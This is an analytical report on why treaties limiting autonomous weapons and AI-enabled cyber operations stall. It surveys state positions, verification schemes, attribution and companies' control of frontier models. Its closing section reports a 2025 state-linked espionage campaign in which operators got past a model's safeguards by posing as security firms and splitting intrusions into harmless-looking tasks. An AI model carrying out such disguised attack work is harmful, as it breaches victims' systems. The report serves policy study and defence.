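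The war in Ukraine gives Russia a practical reason to object to limits on autonomous weapons. Pilots usually steer attack drones by radio, and jamming can cut the link in the last seconds before impact. Software that locks on to the target lets the drone finish the attack without the pilot. Ukraine has the same problem and has adopted similar software. The next step is a drone that flies into a jammed area and finds its own target. Løvold cites reports that autonomous weapons have already killed civilians in Ukraine.

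Russia might lose less from a treaty than its resistance suggests. The expert group's definition excludes weapons that attack only a target a person has chosen, so the rules would probably not cover a drone that steers itself to such a target on its final approach. They would cover drones that search for targets. Russia may want to keep the option of using those drones, or may not want to give its European opponents a diplomatic success during the war. Its public statements do not show which reason matters more.

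Israel has a small population and long experience of fighting with advanced technology. It makes and exports loitering munitions such as the radar-hunting Harpy, so binding rules could restrict both its exports and its own use of these weapons. It voted with the United States and Russia in October.

India's position is less fixed. It voted against the 2023 resolution and has called a treaty premature, but it was not among the five states that voted no in 2026. India has border disputes with two nuclear powers, China and Pakistan, and its officials are wary of arms control that appears to suit a neighbour. Pakistan is one of the treaty's oldest supporters. On 2 November, India and Israel cast the only votes against a resolution on regional control of conventional arms, which Pakistan and Belarus had proposed and 180 states supported, according to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote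 against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026). That resolution did not concern autonomous weapons, so India's vote is evidence only of its general caution.

*'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting* (Busby and Cuthbertson, 2018) named South Korea, Israel and Australia as opponents alongside the United States and Russia. South Korea and Australia did not vote against the October 2026 resolution, but their shift made little difference in a forum where Russia could block the mandate alone.

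### China, the Europeans and the seven states

China supports rules in principle. In April 2018 it told the expert group that it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development. This position gave China a reputation for supporting restraint, which appeals to the many developing countries that want a treaty. Its factories and armed forces gave up nothing, because China defined fully autonomous weapons so narrowly.

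On a more generous reading, Beijing might accept a protocol with a very narrow upper tier, because China's 2022 distinction between unacceptable and acceptable systems has the same structure as the two-tier approach that treaty supporters favour. Its abstention in October 2026 fits either reading, since China avoided voting against a popular text without committing itself to negotiations.

France and Germany want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. They submitted a joint proposal with Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (UNIDIR, 2023). In 2025 both joined a statement, with 44 signatories at publication, in favour of negotiating from the chair's draft (CCW, 2025). France is the strongest military power among the signatories. Its defence minister, Florence Parly, said in 2019 that France would not let a fully autonomous machine decide who lives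 or dies, and its defence ethics committee later accepted weapons with partial autonomy. This two-tier treaty would therefore require France to give up only weapons it has already rejected, while putting pressure on governments that have made no such promise.

Britain is not on the list. It has long held that existing law is enough, and in 2023 it joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and others in submitting draft articles that based their prohibitions on humanitarian law. This keeps its policy close to that of the United States, the ally it works with most. Public opinion has not forced a change, although Løvold reports a poll in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, helped produce the poll, and respondents who favour one may not care enough to vote on it.

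The seven states that proposed immediate negotiations are not leading developers of these weapons. They would give up little under a treaty, and it would protect them from stronger armies and from any armed group that might buy cheap autonomous drones. Opponents can fairly object that it's easy to renounce weapons you don't have. Belgium is a partial exception, because it banned anti-personnel mines in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006 under its own laws, before most of its NATO allies were willing to.

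Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was "moving faster than diplomacy" (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). But on the last day he also urged delegates not to leave "with empty hands" (The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026).

### What Russia and China want for cyberspace

Russia put information security on the UN's agenda in 1998 with a resolution that the General Assembly adopted without a vote. In September 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the Assembly a voluntary code of conduct, and Russia published a draft of a binding convention the same month. A revised code followed in 2015. In 2023 Russia submitted an updated outline of a convention with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria.

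These proposals cover more than hacking. Western governments usually speak of cybersecurity, meaning protecting computers, networks and data. Russia and China speak of information security, which can also include protecting a society from what people read. Under the 2011 code, states would cooperate in curbing information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability. A government could use that wording against a foreign intelligence service that steals its files, or against a foreign website that criticises its leaders.

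Moscow and Beijing hope to gain control over content and to restrain an adversary with strong cyber capabilities. Russian and Chinese officials can point to Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant and that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel. A UN convention would also give Russia the say in the rules that it lacked under the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, which Russia has never joined.

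Western officials doubt that Russia would obey the treaty it has proposed. The United States and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did billions of dollars in damage to companies worldwide. Russia denied responsibility. If outsiders cannot prove a breach, a government that expects to cheat loses little by signing, while one with independent courts and a free press may find it harder to cheat.

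China's position partly overlaps with Russia's. China helped write the codes of conduct and emphasises each state's sovereignty over its own networks, but it did not co-sponsor the 2023 outline. Voluntary codes may suit China better, because they can establish the principle of sovereignty without restricting its intelligence services.

Russia's legal arguments differ between the two fields. In Geneva it holds that existing humanitarian law is adequate for autonomous weapons. In 2017 it resisted spelling out how that law applies to cyberspace, where it argues that states need a new convention. These positions may be consistent if Russia regards cyber operations as political interference that the law of war does not address. A simpler explanation is that Russia wants new law where it expects other states to lose more from it than Russia would.

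### What Western governments want instead

The United States, Britain and their allies argue that the UN Charter and humanitarian law already apply to cyber operations and that voluntary norms can fill the gaps. They fear that a convention would legitimise censorship and that nobody could check whether the parties obeyed it. Existing law also allows them to respond with self-defence and countermeasures. In its statement after the talks broke down in 2017, the United States treated those rights as the most important thing to put in writing.

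Western governments disagree about how far existing international law restricts cyber operations. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said international law has no specific rule against violating another state's sovereignty by cyber means, beyond the ban on intervention. In 2019 the French armed forces ministry said a state's unauthorised entry into French systems may itself breach French sovereignty. The British position leaves agencies more room to work inside foreign networks. France also spies on other states, but its position gives victims grounds to complain about intrusions that cause no damage.

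| Government | Autonomous weapons | States' conduct in cyberspace | Main interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Existing law and voluntary texts | Existing law and voluntary norms | Freedom to use and develop its capabilities |
| Russia | No new binding rules | A binding convention | Keeping battlefield options, limiting foreign influence at home |
| China | A ban on a very narrow category | New rules based on sovereignty | Limiting rivals at little cost |
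| Britain | Existing law and voluntary texts | Existing law and voluntary norms | Room to act, closeness to the United States |
| France and Germany | A treaty with bans and restrictions | Existing law and voluntary norms | Limits on weapons they do not want, and an open internet |

The United States has the most consistent position across the two fields, while Russia and the two continental powers reverse theirs from one to the other. A government's general attitude to treaties is therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to one on AI-enabled cyber operations.

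### Why cyber operations are harder to give up

Governments use cyber intrusion every day, while they use autonomous weapons mostly in war. In 2015 the United States disclosed that intruders had taken records on more than 20 million people from its personnel office, and American officials privately blamed China. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told Congress that the theft was intelligence collection and warned against condemning it, acknowledging that the United States did the same kind of thing.

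Governments tolerate espionage only up to a point. In 2021 the United States imposed sanctions and expelled Russian diplomats, partly over the SolarWinds intrusion, in which spies hid a backdoor in a software update that thousands of organisations installed. But governments generally punish such operations as hostile acts without claiming that all espionage is illegal, because that claim would apply to their own services. An agreement banning intrusion would require them to give up something they rely on in peacetime, including to check what their rivals are doing.

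Secrecy makes the bargaining even harder. An army can display a drone and still use it, but a state that reveals a software flaw usually loses it because the software's maker fixes it. Governments therefore can't easily show what they are offering to give up. Their own diplomats may not know, since intelligence agencies share such details with few people.

Since 2018 the Pentagon's stated policy has been to "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile activity at its source, often in foreign networks, before it reaches the United States. A rule against entering other countries' systems would therefore limit American defence as well as American attacks. Chinese or Russian officials who find an American intruder cannot tell whether it is there to defend or to attack.

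### How the American lead in AI changes the bargaining

As of late 2026, the strongest AI models are American, and Chinese open-weight models trail them by months. American agencies accuse Chinese companies of narrowing the gap by copying American models. The two governments would gain and lose from different limits.

A freeze on capabilities at today's level would preserve the American lead, so China would have little reason to accept it. The United States would object to a threshold that only its own models had crossed. Limits on who may use a model are easier for the United States, which has already ordered a company to shut foreigners out. Chinese developers attract users around the world by publishing their models, so a ban on publishing would hurt them but leave American companies' paid services intact.

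This kind of deadlock has happened before. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, offered to give up its bombs after an international authority had established control over atomic energy. The Soviet Union wanted a ban first and inspection later. Each side proposed the order that protected its own position, and the talks failed.

A lead of months is much less secure than the American nuclear monopoly seemed in 1946. During a long negotiation, neither government could be sure which side of a fixed limit it would be on when the agreement took effect. This uncertainty could make a neutral rule easier to accept, but it could also persuade both governments to wait until they know who is ahead.

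### The new American policy on cyber operations

In August 2026 the White House issued a memorandum on cyber-enabled crime that lets vetted American companies carry out specified surveillance of foreign criminal organisations, but not of other states. The government must approve each operation in writing, according to *Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026). Baldoni, a former head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, sees the memorandum as a model for dealing with attacks by AI agents, which can adapt after a failure, copy themselves easily and cross borders faster than a government can organise a response.

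Under Baldoni's proposal, the rules depend on who controls the system. Governments would set thresholds in advance, and a company could then act at once on systems it runs itself, for example by suspending an agent or cutting off its access. A defensive agent could also block connections and isolate machines in the network it protects. Entering an adversary's or another country's systems would need government authorisation. This would let machines act freely where speed matters most and keep people responsible for the step most likely to start an international dispute.

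The American policy could still cause such disputes. Criminals rent servers in third countries and hijack computers without their owners' knowledge, so a company following a criminal group may enter a system in a country that has not consented. Under the French view of sovereignty, that country's government could complain even if the company only looked. France also launched the Paris Call in 2018, a political commitment that asks supporters to stop companies from hacking back for their own purposes, and the United States joined it in 2021. Written approval lets American officials argue that a company is acting for the state, but this also makes the United States answerable for what the company does.

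The policy gives Washington another reason to resist a broad ban on intrusion, because the ban would cover surveillance that Washington has just authorised. A narrower agreement against criminal groups would fit the policy much better, but cooperation would be difficult because American and Russian officials disagree about which groups are criminals and who shelters them.

### Do states ever limit weapons they find useful?

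Sceptics of both treaties often argue that governments give up only weapons they do not need. Ruben Brekelmans, as Dutch defence minister, described military AI as a "prisoner's dilemma", Newswav reports. Two rivals in such a dilemma would both be better off if neither had a weapon, but each does better by building it whatever the other decides. Building it keeps a state from being exposed if its rival does the same, and gives it an advantage if its rival holds back. An agreement can help only if each side can detect cheating soon enough to respond.

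Some governments don't see a dilemma. If American officials believe their argument that autonomy can protect civilians, they may prefer a world in which both sides have autonomous weapons to one in which neither does. They would then have no reason to want a treaty, even one with perfect inspections. Treaty supporters would have to change that judgment, for example with evidence of how the weapons perform, before guarantees of Russian or Chinese compliance could matter.

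The sceptics have a historical precedent. In 1899 governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. By the time they tried to renew the promise in 1907, airships and aeroplanes had made bombing from the air more practical, and France, Germany and Russia did not join.

The rules for submarines are a closer parallel to human control. A 1936 protocol required a submarine to put a merchant ship's crew in a place of safety before sinking the ship. Germany accepted it. But submarines depended on staying hidden, and surfacing to do this exposed them, so the rule broke down in the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Requiring a person to approve each strike could put a drone in a jammed area at a similar disadvantage.

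In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. All five border Russia, which never joined it. They had given up the mines when an invasion seemed unlikely, and reconsidered after Russia's full-scale attack on Ukraine.

But states have sometimes agreed to limit useful weapons. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships, then the main measure of naval power, and scrapped many they had built or begun. The limits held until Japan left the system in 1936. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, including modern missiles that both had deployed in Europe. The agreement lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew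 and accused Russia of violating it, which Russia denied.

In both cases, rivals gave up the same kind of thing at the same time, and each could count what the other had left. Neither government had to trust an enemy to follow a rule in battle. The mine ban included no comparable exchange with Russia, and the submarine rule required crews to accept danger when breaking the rule would have helped them most.

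Limits on autonomous weapons look harder to check than limits on missiles. Inspectors would learn little by counting drones, because the autonomy is in software that an army can change overnight. A rule on where and for how long a drone may search would also be hardest to keep in combat, as with rules on submarine warfare. The case for banning weapons that target people is somewhat stronger, since armies could still use autonomy against tanks, radars and incoming missiles. They would be giving up one use of the technology, as they did with blinding lasers, although this one is worth more to them.

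What the major powers want in cyber operations depends on the type of operation. Espionage is too useful and too easy to hide for them to trade limits on it as they did with missiles. Shutting down a hospital is much less useful to a state, and governments have reason to renounce it to protect their own hospitals, even if they keep spying. They also share an interest in keeping powerful attack tools away from criminals. The states with the best tools would lose nothing by such a limit, so they can accept it more easily, but other states have reason to ask what they are offering in return.

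## Checking whether states keep their promises

Under the naval treaty of 1922, each government could find out what the others were building, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to disguise. Rivals would find it much harder to check a promise to keep a person in charge of every drone strike, or a promise to stay out of foreign hospitals' computers.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, found that nearly 40 percent of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

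Gubrud and Altmann (2013) point out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that the bans on blinding lasers and on fragments invisible to X-rays have no compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them. But armies had little to gain from breaking those bans. An army whose drones must fly through jamming has a strong reason to cheat on a rule about human control, so its rivals would want evidence that it was complying.

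### Autonomy can be a software setting

A drone with a camera, a radio link and software that recognises vehicles could have two modes, one in which it marks a vehicle and waits for an operator to approve the attack, and one in which it attacks without waiting. The drone would look the same in both modes. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that autonomy might be "just a setting" on a weapon that people otherwise control remotely.

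Inspectors could in principle read the software, but Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject this as far too intrusive. Altmann adds that the owner could load a different version soon after the inspectors left, and quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

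Gubrud and Altmann, who belong to a group that campaigns for a ban, therefore proposed checking individual attacks afterwards. The control console would record what the operator saw, their hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The army would keep this recording. A tamper-resistant device would compute a short code from it, called a hash, and store the hash with the time. Changing a single bit of the recording would produce a different hash, but nobody could reconstruct the recording from the hash. A second device on the weapon would log when the weapon fired and receive the hash from the console by radio.

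Inspectors from a treaty organisation would regularly collect the codes, which would be useless to an enemy. Months later, they could ask for the recordings of some attacks, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. If a recording produced the stored code, they would know that nobody had altered the recording, and could see whether a person had ordered the attack before the weapon fired.

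Altmann expects the cost to be negligible because armies already record remote-controlled attacks. But he acknowledges that the scheme needs testing and that researchers have yet to study systematically how an army might cheat. An army could, for example, keep some weapons off the register. The scheme also relies on a working radio link, so it would work poorly for drones in Ukraine when jamming cuts the link just before impact. And a recording can show that an operator approved a strike, but not how carefully the operator considered it.

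Kallenborn looks for evidence in the weapons. Ukraine and Russia have each fielded more than a million drones and lose many of them, so investigators can collect the wreckage. A drone that cannot receive commands almost certainly chose its own target, while one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. Very fast reactions, or hundreds of drones adapting together, would also suggest autonomy. But military drones may encrypt their data or self-destruct, and investigators have fewer reference samples for them than for commercial models.

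A case from Libya shows how such a dispute can remain open. In March 2021, a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could do this.

### Why cyber tools are harder to inspect

Inspectors traditionally check where weapons are, how many there are, whether some measurable property exceeds a limit, and who sells what to whom. Reinhold and Reuter (2024) find in *Verification in Cyberspace* that only the third check, on measurable limits, suits cyberspace. People can copy a malicious program instantly, store it in several countries at once, or hide it in an encrypted part of a disk that looks like empty space. If inspectors did find an attack tool, its owner could say, perhaps truthfully, that they used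 it to test their own defences.

A thorough inspection would require access to all of a government's networks. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, consider this unthinkable because inspectors would learn the weaknesses they would need to break in. Governments could spy on each other instead, as they did in the Cold War. But while a missile silo can be photographed by satellite, seeing what is on a network requires entering it, and the other government may mistake this for the start of an attack.

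Showing a cyber tool to inspectors can also ruin it. Reinhold and Reuter cite a 2017 RAND study which estimated that an exploit for an undisclosed flaw lasts 6.9 years on average, so an agency that revealed its collection would risk losing years of use. The estimate may now be too high, since software makers have begun using AI to find and fix flaws much faster.

According to Reinhold and Reuter, a facility's electricity supply, cooling, network capacity, connections to other networks and number of maintenance staff can be observed from outside. In 2013 the security company Mandiant used the expansion of network capacity as supporting evidence that a Chinese army unit was behind intrusions into American companies. Such measurements can show that a cyber force is growing, but not what it is doing. Logs of network connections would show more, but they could also expose secrets unrelated to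 the agreement.

### When inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why governments so often refuse to let inspectors in. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma are usually thought to fail to agree on limits because each expects the other to cheat, but Coe and Vaynman consider this explanation incomplete, because a government can remove that fear by allowing inspections.

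In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it, and an agreement has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the watching state must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating isn't worthwhile. The security requirement is that the watching state must not learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. For example, an inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. The first requirement sets a minimum level of openness and the second sets a maximum, so no agreement can work if the minimum is higher than the maximum.

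A state doesn't have to open itself to inspection if its rival can see enough with satellites and spies. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement is always possible if inspection reveals nothing else of military value, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the state can accept closer and closer monitoring without making itself less secure.

They test the theory on three cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits without inspections. The great powers could agree to limit battleships because their spies could count them. During the Cold War, most American-Soviet agreements covered weapons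 that each side could monitor by itself.

Inspectors would have to examine an autonomous weapon's targeting software to learn whether it could attack by itself, but an enemy who understood that software could learn how to deceive it. Gubrud and Altmann's codes would ease this problem by letting states give evidence of compliance without revealing the software. The problem is worse for cyber operations, because inspectors would need nearly full access and even a little access can be dangerous. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit without inspections than warships with a similar impact.

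### Telling military from civilian uses

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later studied how a technology's civilian uses affect this trade-off. They rate technologies on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors examining a widely used technology are likely to learn about many other things.

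Their study covers 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: satellites could check the limits | Warships: states relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Production of nuclear material: states accepted close inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since the 1970s: almost no agreements |

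Limits on a technology can become easier to check as the technology changes. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger, so American negotiators stopped demanding inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group a "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for verifying compliance. Cyber weapons clearly belong in this group. The list excludes technologies that are only components of weapons, so autonomy is not on it, but they expect military AI to face the same difficulties.

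The first scale doesn't quite fit autonomous weapons. A radar-hunting munition looks nothing like a civilian aircraft, so its military purpose is obvious. Treaty inspectors would need to know whether it attacks by itself or on command, and both are military uses. The second scale fits better, because armies use the same kinds of image recognition and navigation software in many systems, and carmakers use them too.

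Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments concerned about technologies in the dead zone should limit behaviour instead of capabilities, because others can see what an action does. The drawback is that a state can respond only after the damage is done. For *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (2023), Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter interviewed specialists in the field, who, according to Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach*, saw no realistic way to verify limits on cyber tools and also preferred to ban certain actions.

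### How much detection is enough

An agreement can survive even if some cheating goes unnoticed. A repeated game, a simple model of rivals who deal with each other over many periods, shows how likely detection has to be for that to happen. A state receives T in a period when it cheats undetected, R when both sides hold back, and P once the agreement has broken down, where T > R > P. The state gives the next period a weight of d, between 0 and 1, relative to the present one. If a state cheats, its rival detects it with probability p in each period, and detection ends the agreement for good.

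Cheating once gains the state T − R immediately. If the rival notices, the state loses R − P in every later period, which is worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Restraint therefore holds if

p ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P)).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the probability of detection must be at least 0.11 when d is 0.9, and at least 0.67 when d is 0.6. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure the real payoffs, but they show that an impatient government needs much more monitoring than a patient one to keep its promises. A government fighting for survival cares mostly about the present, which helps explain why the submarine rules broke down in wartime.

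Deterrence also depends on how much the state would lose from a breakdown. If P were 2.5, so that the state lost very little, the required probability of detection would rise to 0.44 for the patient government. For the impatient one it would be above 1, so even certain detection would not be enough.

False accusations make agreements harder to sustain, because a state that may lose the benefits even if it complies has less reason to comply. If a false accusation destroys the agreement with probability q in each period, the required p rises by 2q with the payoffs in the first example.

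| Weight on the future (d) | Required p with no false accusations | Required p with false accusations in 5 percent of periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring may miss a violation but never wrongly detects one. False alarms matter in their own Iraqi case, because American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons.

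### How investigators identify an attacker

False accusations are a serious possibility in cyber operations because a victim can know exactly what happened without knowing who did it. Investigators begin with the malicious code, the servers it contacted and any mistakes the attackers made. They compare these with earlier operations, then consider what the attackers were looking for, how much skill and money they needed, and which government would benefit. Intelligence agencies may also have intercepted messages or access to the attackers' computers.

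Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as reducing uncertainty at three levels: the technical details, the operation as a whole and the political context. They argue that "attribution is what states make of it", meaning that the result depends partly on how much effort a government puts in and how much is at stake.

WhisperGate, a destructive program that struck Ukrainian organisations in January 2022, shows how long attribution can take. Britain publicly linked it to Russian military intelligence in May 2022, and American prosecutors charged five of that service's officers in September 2024. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025), which also attributes the attack to Russian military intelligence, uses the case to explore the difficulties of attribution.

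Shared tools can mislead investigators. The Cipher Brief notes that the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks used the same exploit, reportedly stolen from the US National Security Agency, though governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. Attackers may also plant false evidence. The program that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained forged traces pointing to North Korean hackers, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed the forgery within weeks, and Britain and the United States later blamed Russian military intelligence. In 1998, American officials first suspected Iraq of breaking into military computers, but the intruders were two Californian teenagers and an Israeli accomplice.

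Governments have become better at attributing cyber attacks since then. Egloff argues in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that attribution remains tedious but that, contrary to conventional wisdom, investigators have identified those behind much of the significant activity. Accused states seldom confirm such findings, but in December 2024 Chinese officials at a private meeting linked the Volt Typhoon intrusions to American support for Taiwan. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, the remarks were indirect, but most of the American delegation took them as an admission.

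The known cases don't show how many operations went unnoticed, and they are better evidence about the large intelligence powers than about other countries. In an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), an expert said that very few states could attribute malicious cyber activity with high confidence. A multilateral agreement would need more than confident attribution because, as Borghard and Lonergan point out, the state that detects a violation has to convince the other parties. Its best evidence may come from a source it cannot reveal. If the parties decided by consensus, the accused state could also block a formal finding.

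Outside monitoring can be useful even without such proof. After the United States and China agreed in 2015 to stop stealing commercial secrets, private security firms reported less of this spying, though China-US Focus notes that the decline may have begun before the agreement.

### What AI adds to the evidence

Reinhold and Reuter (2022), in *Cyber Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI to make attribution harder. Investigators often rely on recurring habits in an attacker's code, but a model can write new code for every operation. Two unrelated groups using the same model may also leave similar traces.

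But an attacker who uses a company's model also leaves a record with that company. Anthropic could examine activity on its own service, which the victims could not, so it was able to report that groups linked to China had used Claude in 2025. Such logs may contain the attackers' instructions, which are much better evidence of intent than fragments of code. They would not settle every dispute, since China might not trust an American company's account of its own customers. Sealed codes like those Altmann proposes could at least show that the company had not later changed the logs. An intelligence service could avoid leaving this record by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

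Model release dates can also help identify who carried out an operation. If it required abilities that no open-weight model had at the time, investigators could narrow the suspects to those with access to a frontier model, including anyone who had stolen one. This would work only for operations carried out in the few months before open-weight models caught up, and even then a skilled team might have done the work without AI.

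Computing use is the easiest of these to observe from outside, because training a frontier model takes large data centres that use a lot of electricity. Most research on verifying AI agreements therefore concentrates on data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report posted online in 2025, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how governments could check three kinds of rule. They conclude that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but that governments with the political will can often use physical inspections of data centres instead.

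*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, proposes six layers of checks, so that one can make up for another's weaknesses. One layer uses security features built into AI chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Many of the devices do not exist yet or still need testing against determined cheating.

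These methods might allow inspectors to confirm that a company had tested a model before releasing it, without seeing the model. That would ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off for rules on developing AI, but it would help much less with rules on using AI in cyber operations. The six-layer plan concerns computing on thousands of advanced chips, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into AISI's simulated company network for about $168 in model usage. An attack of that size would be almost impossible to detect from a data centre's electricity use, and an inspector who looked closely enough to find it would also see what other customers were doing.

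## Companies as holders of the most capable cyber AI

An army owns its autonomous weapons and decides when to use them, so when a government signs an agreement on these weapons, its own army has to comply. The strongest cyber-capable AI models run on servers controlled by a few companies, which decide who may use them. A government that promised to keep such a model away from criminals would have to rely on a company to keep the promise.

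Companies are often better placed than governments to act. Baldoni points out that whoever hosts an AI agent may be able to watch, restrict or stop it, which governments usually can't do. Private control of this kind mattered before AI agents. Hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft detected destructive software aimed at Ukrainian networks, alerted Kyiv and sent out new protections through its own security product.

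Companies can also turn down their own government. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk" (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A missile manufacturer has no comparable say over how the army uses its missiles after delivery.

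### How companies control access

The simplest control is to release a model in stages, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected firms in April 2026. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model could make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

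In June the company added 150 organisations in fifteen countries to the programme, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak. Most countries therefore probably had no organisation in it, and their governments had no formal way to ask for a place.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that outside testers and some early partners work with models that have weaker cyber filters. Preventing misuse therefore depends partly on the customer's own security. In August, Anthropic asked everyone testing its unreleased models with weaker filters to cut off internet access by default, tell the model which systems it may access, and monitor it in real time. Anthropic was still writing similar rules for partners using Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards.

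A company can also suspend access, for one account or for everyone. The US government used this power indirectly in June 2026 through its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company shut the models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, treats the order as an escalation in American export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

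Before lifting the controls, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos. According to a Politico report that Bove cites, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. After the order, the company promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. So a company can decide who gets access only if its own government doesn't object, and foreign customers depend on both the company and that government.

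### The 2025 spying campaign

Account monitoring uncovered the best-documented case of a state using a company's model to attack others. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group breached a handful of them.

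Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a way in, and its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. People also chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to keep. Anthropic estimated that they made perhaps four to six important decisions per intrusion campaign. Because people approved these steps, a rule modelled on the Geneva definition would probably not have covered the operation.

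The operators got past the model's safeguards at first by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually. The sustained volume of activity eventually exposed them. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities, but some intrusions had already succeeded.

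Outside experts doubted parts of this account. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces other organisations would need to check whether the same group had attacked them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint and said the techniques were all off the shelf. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared the traces privately with firms it has agreements with.

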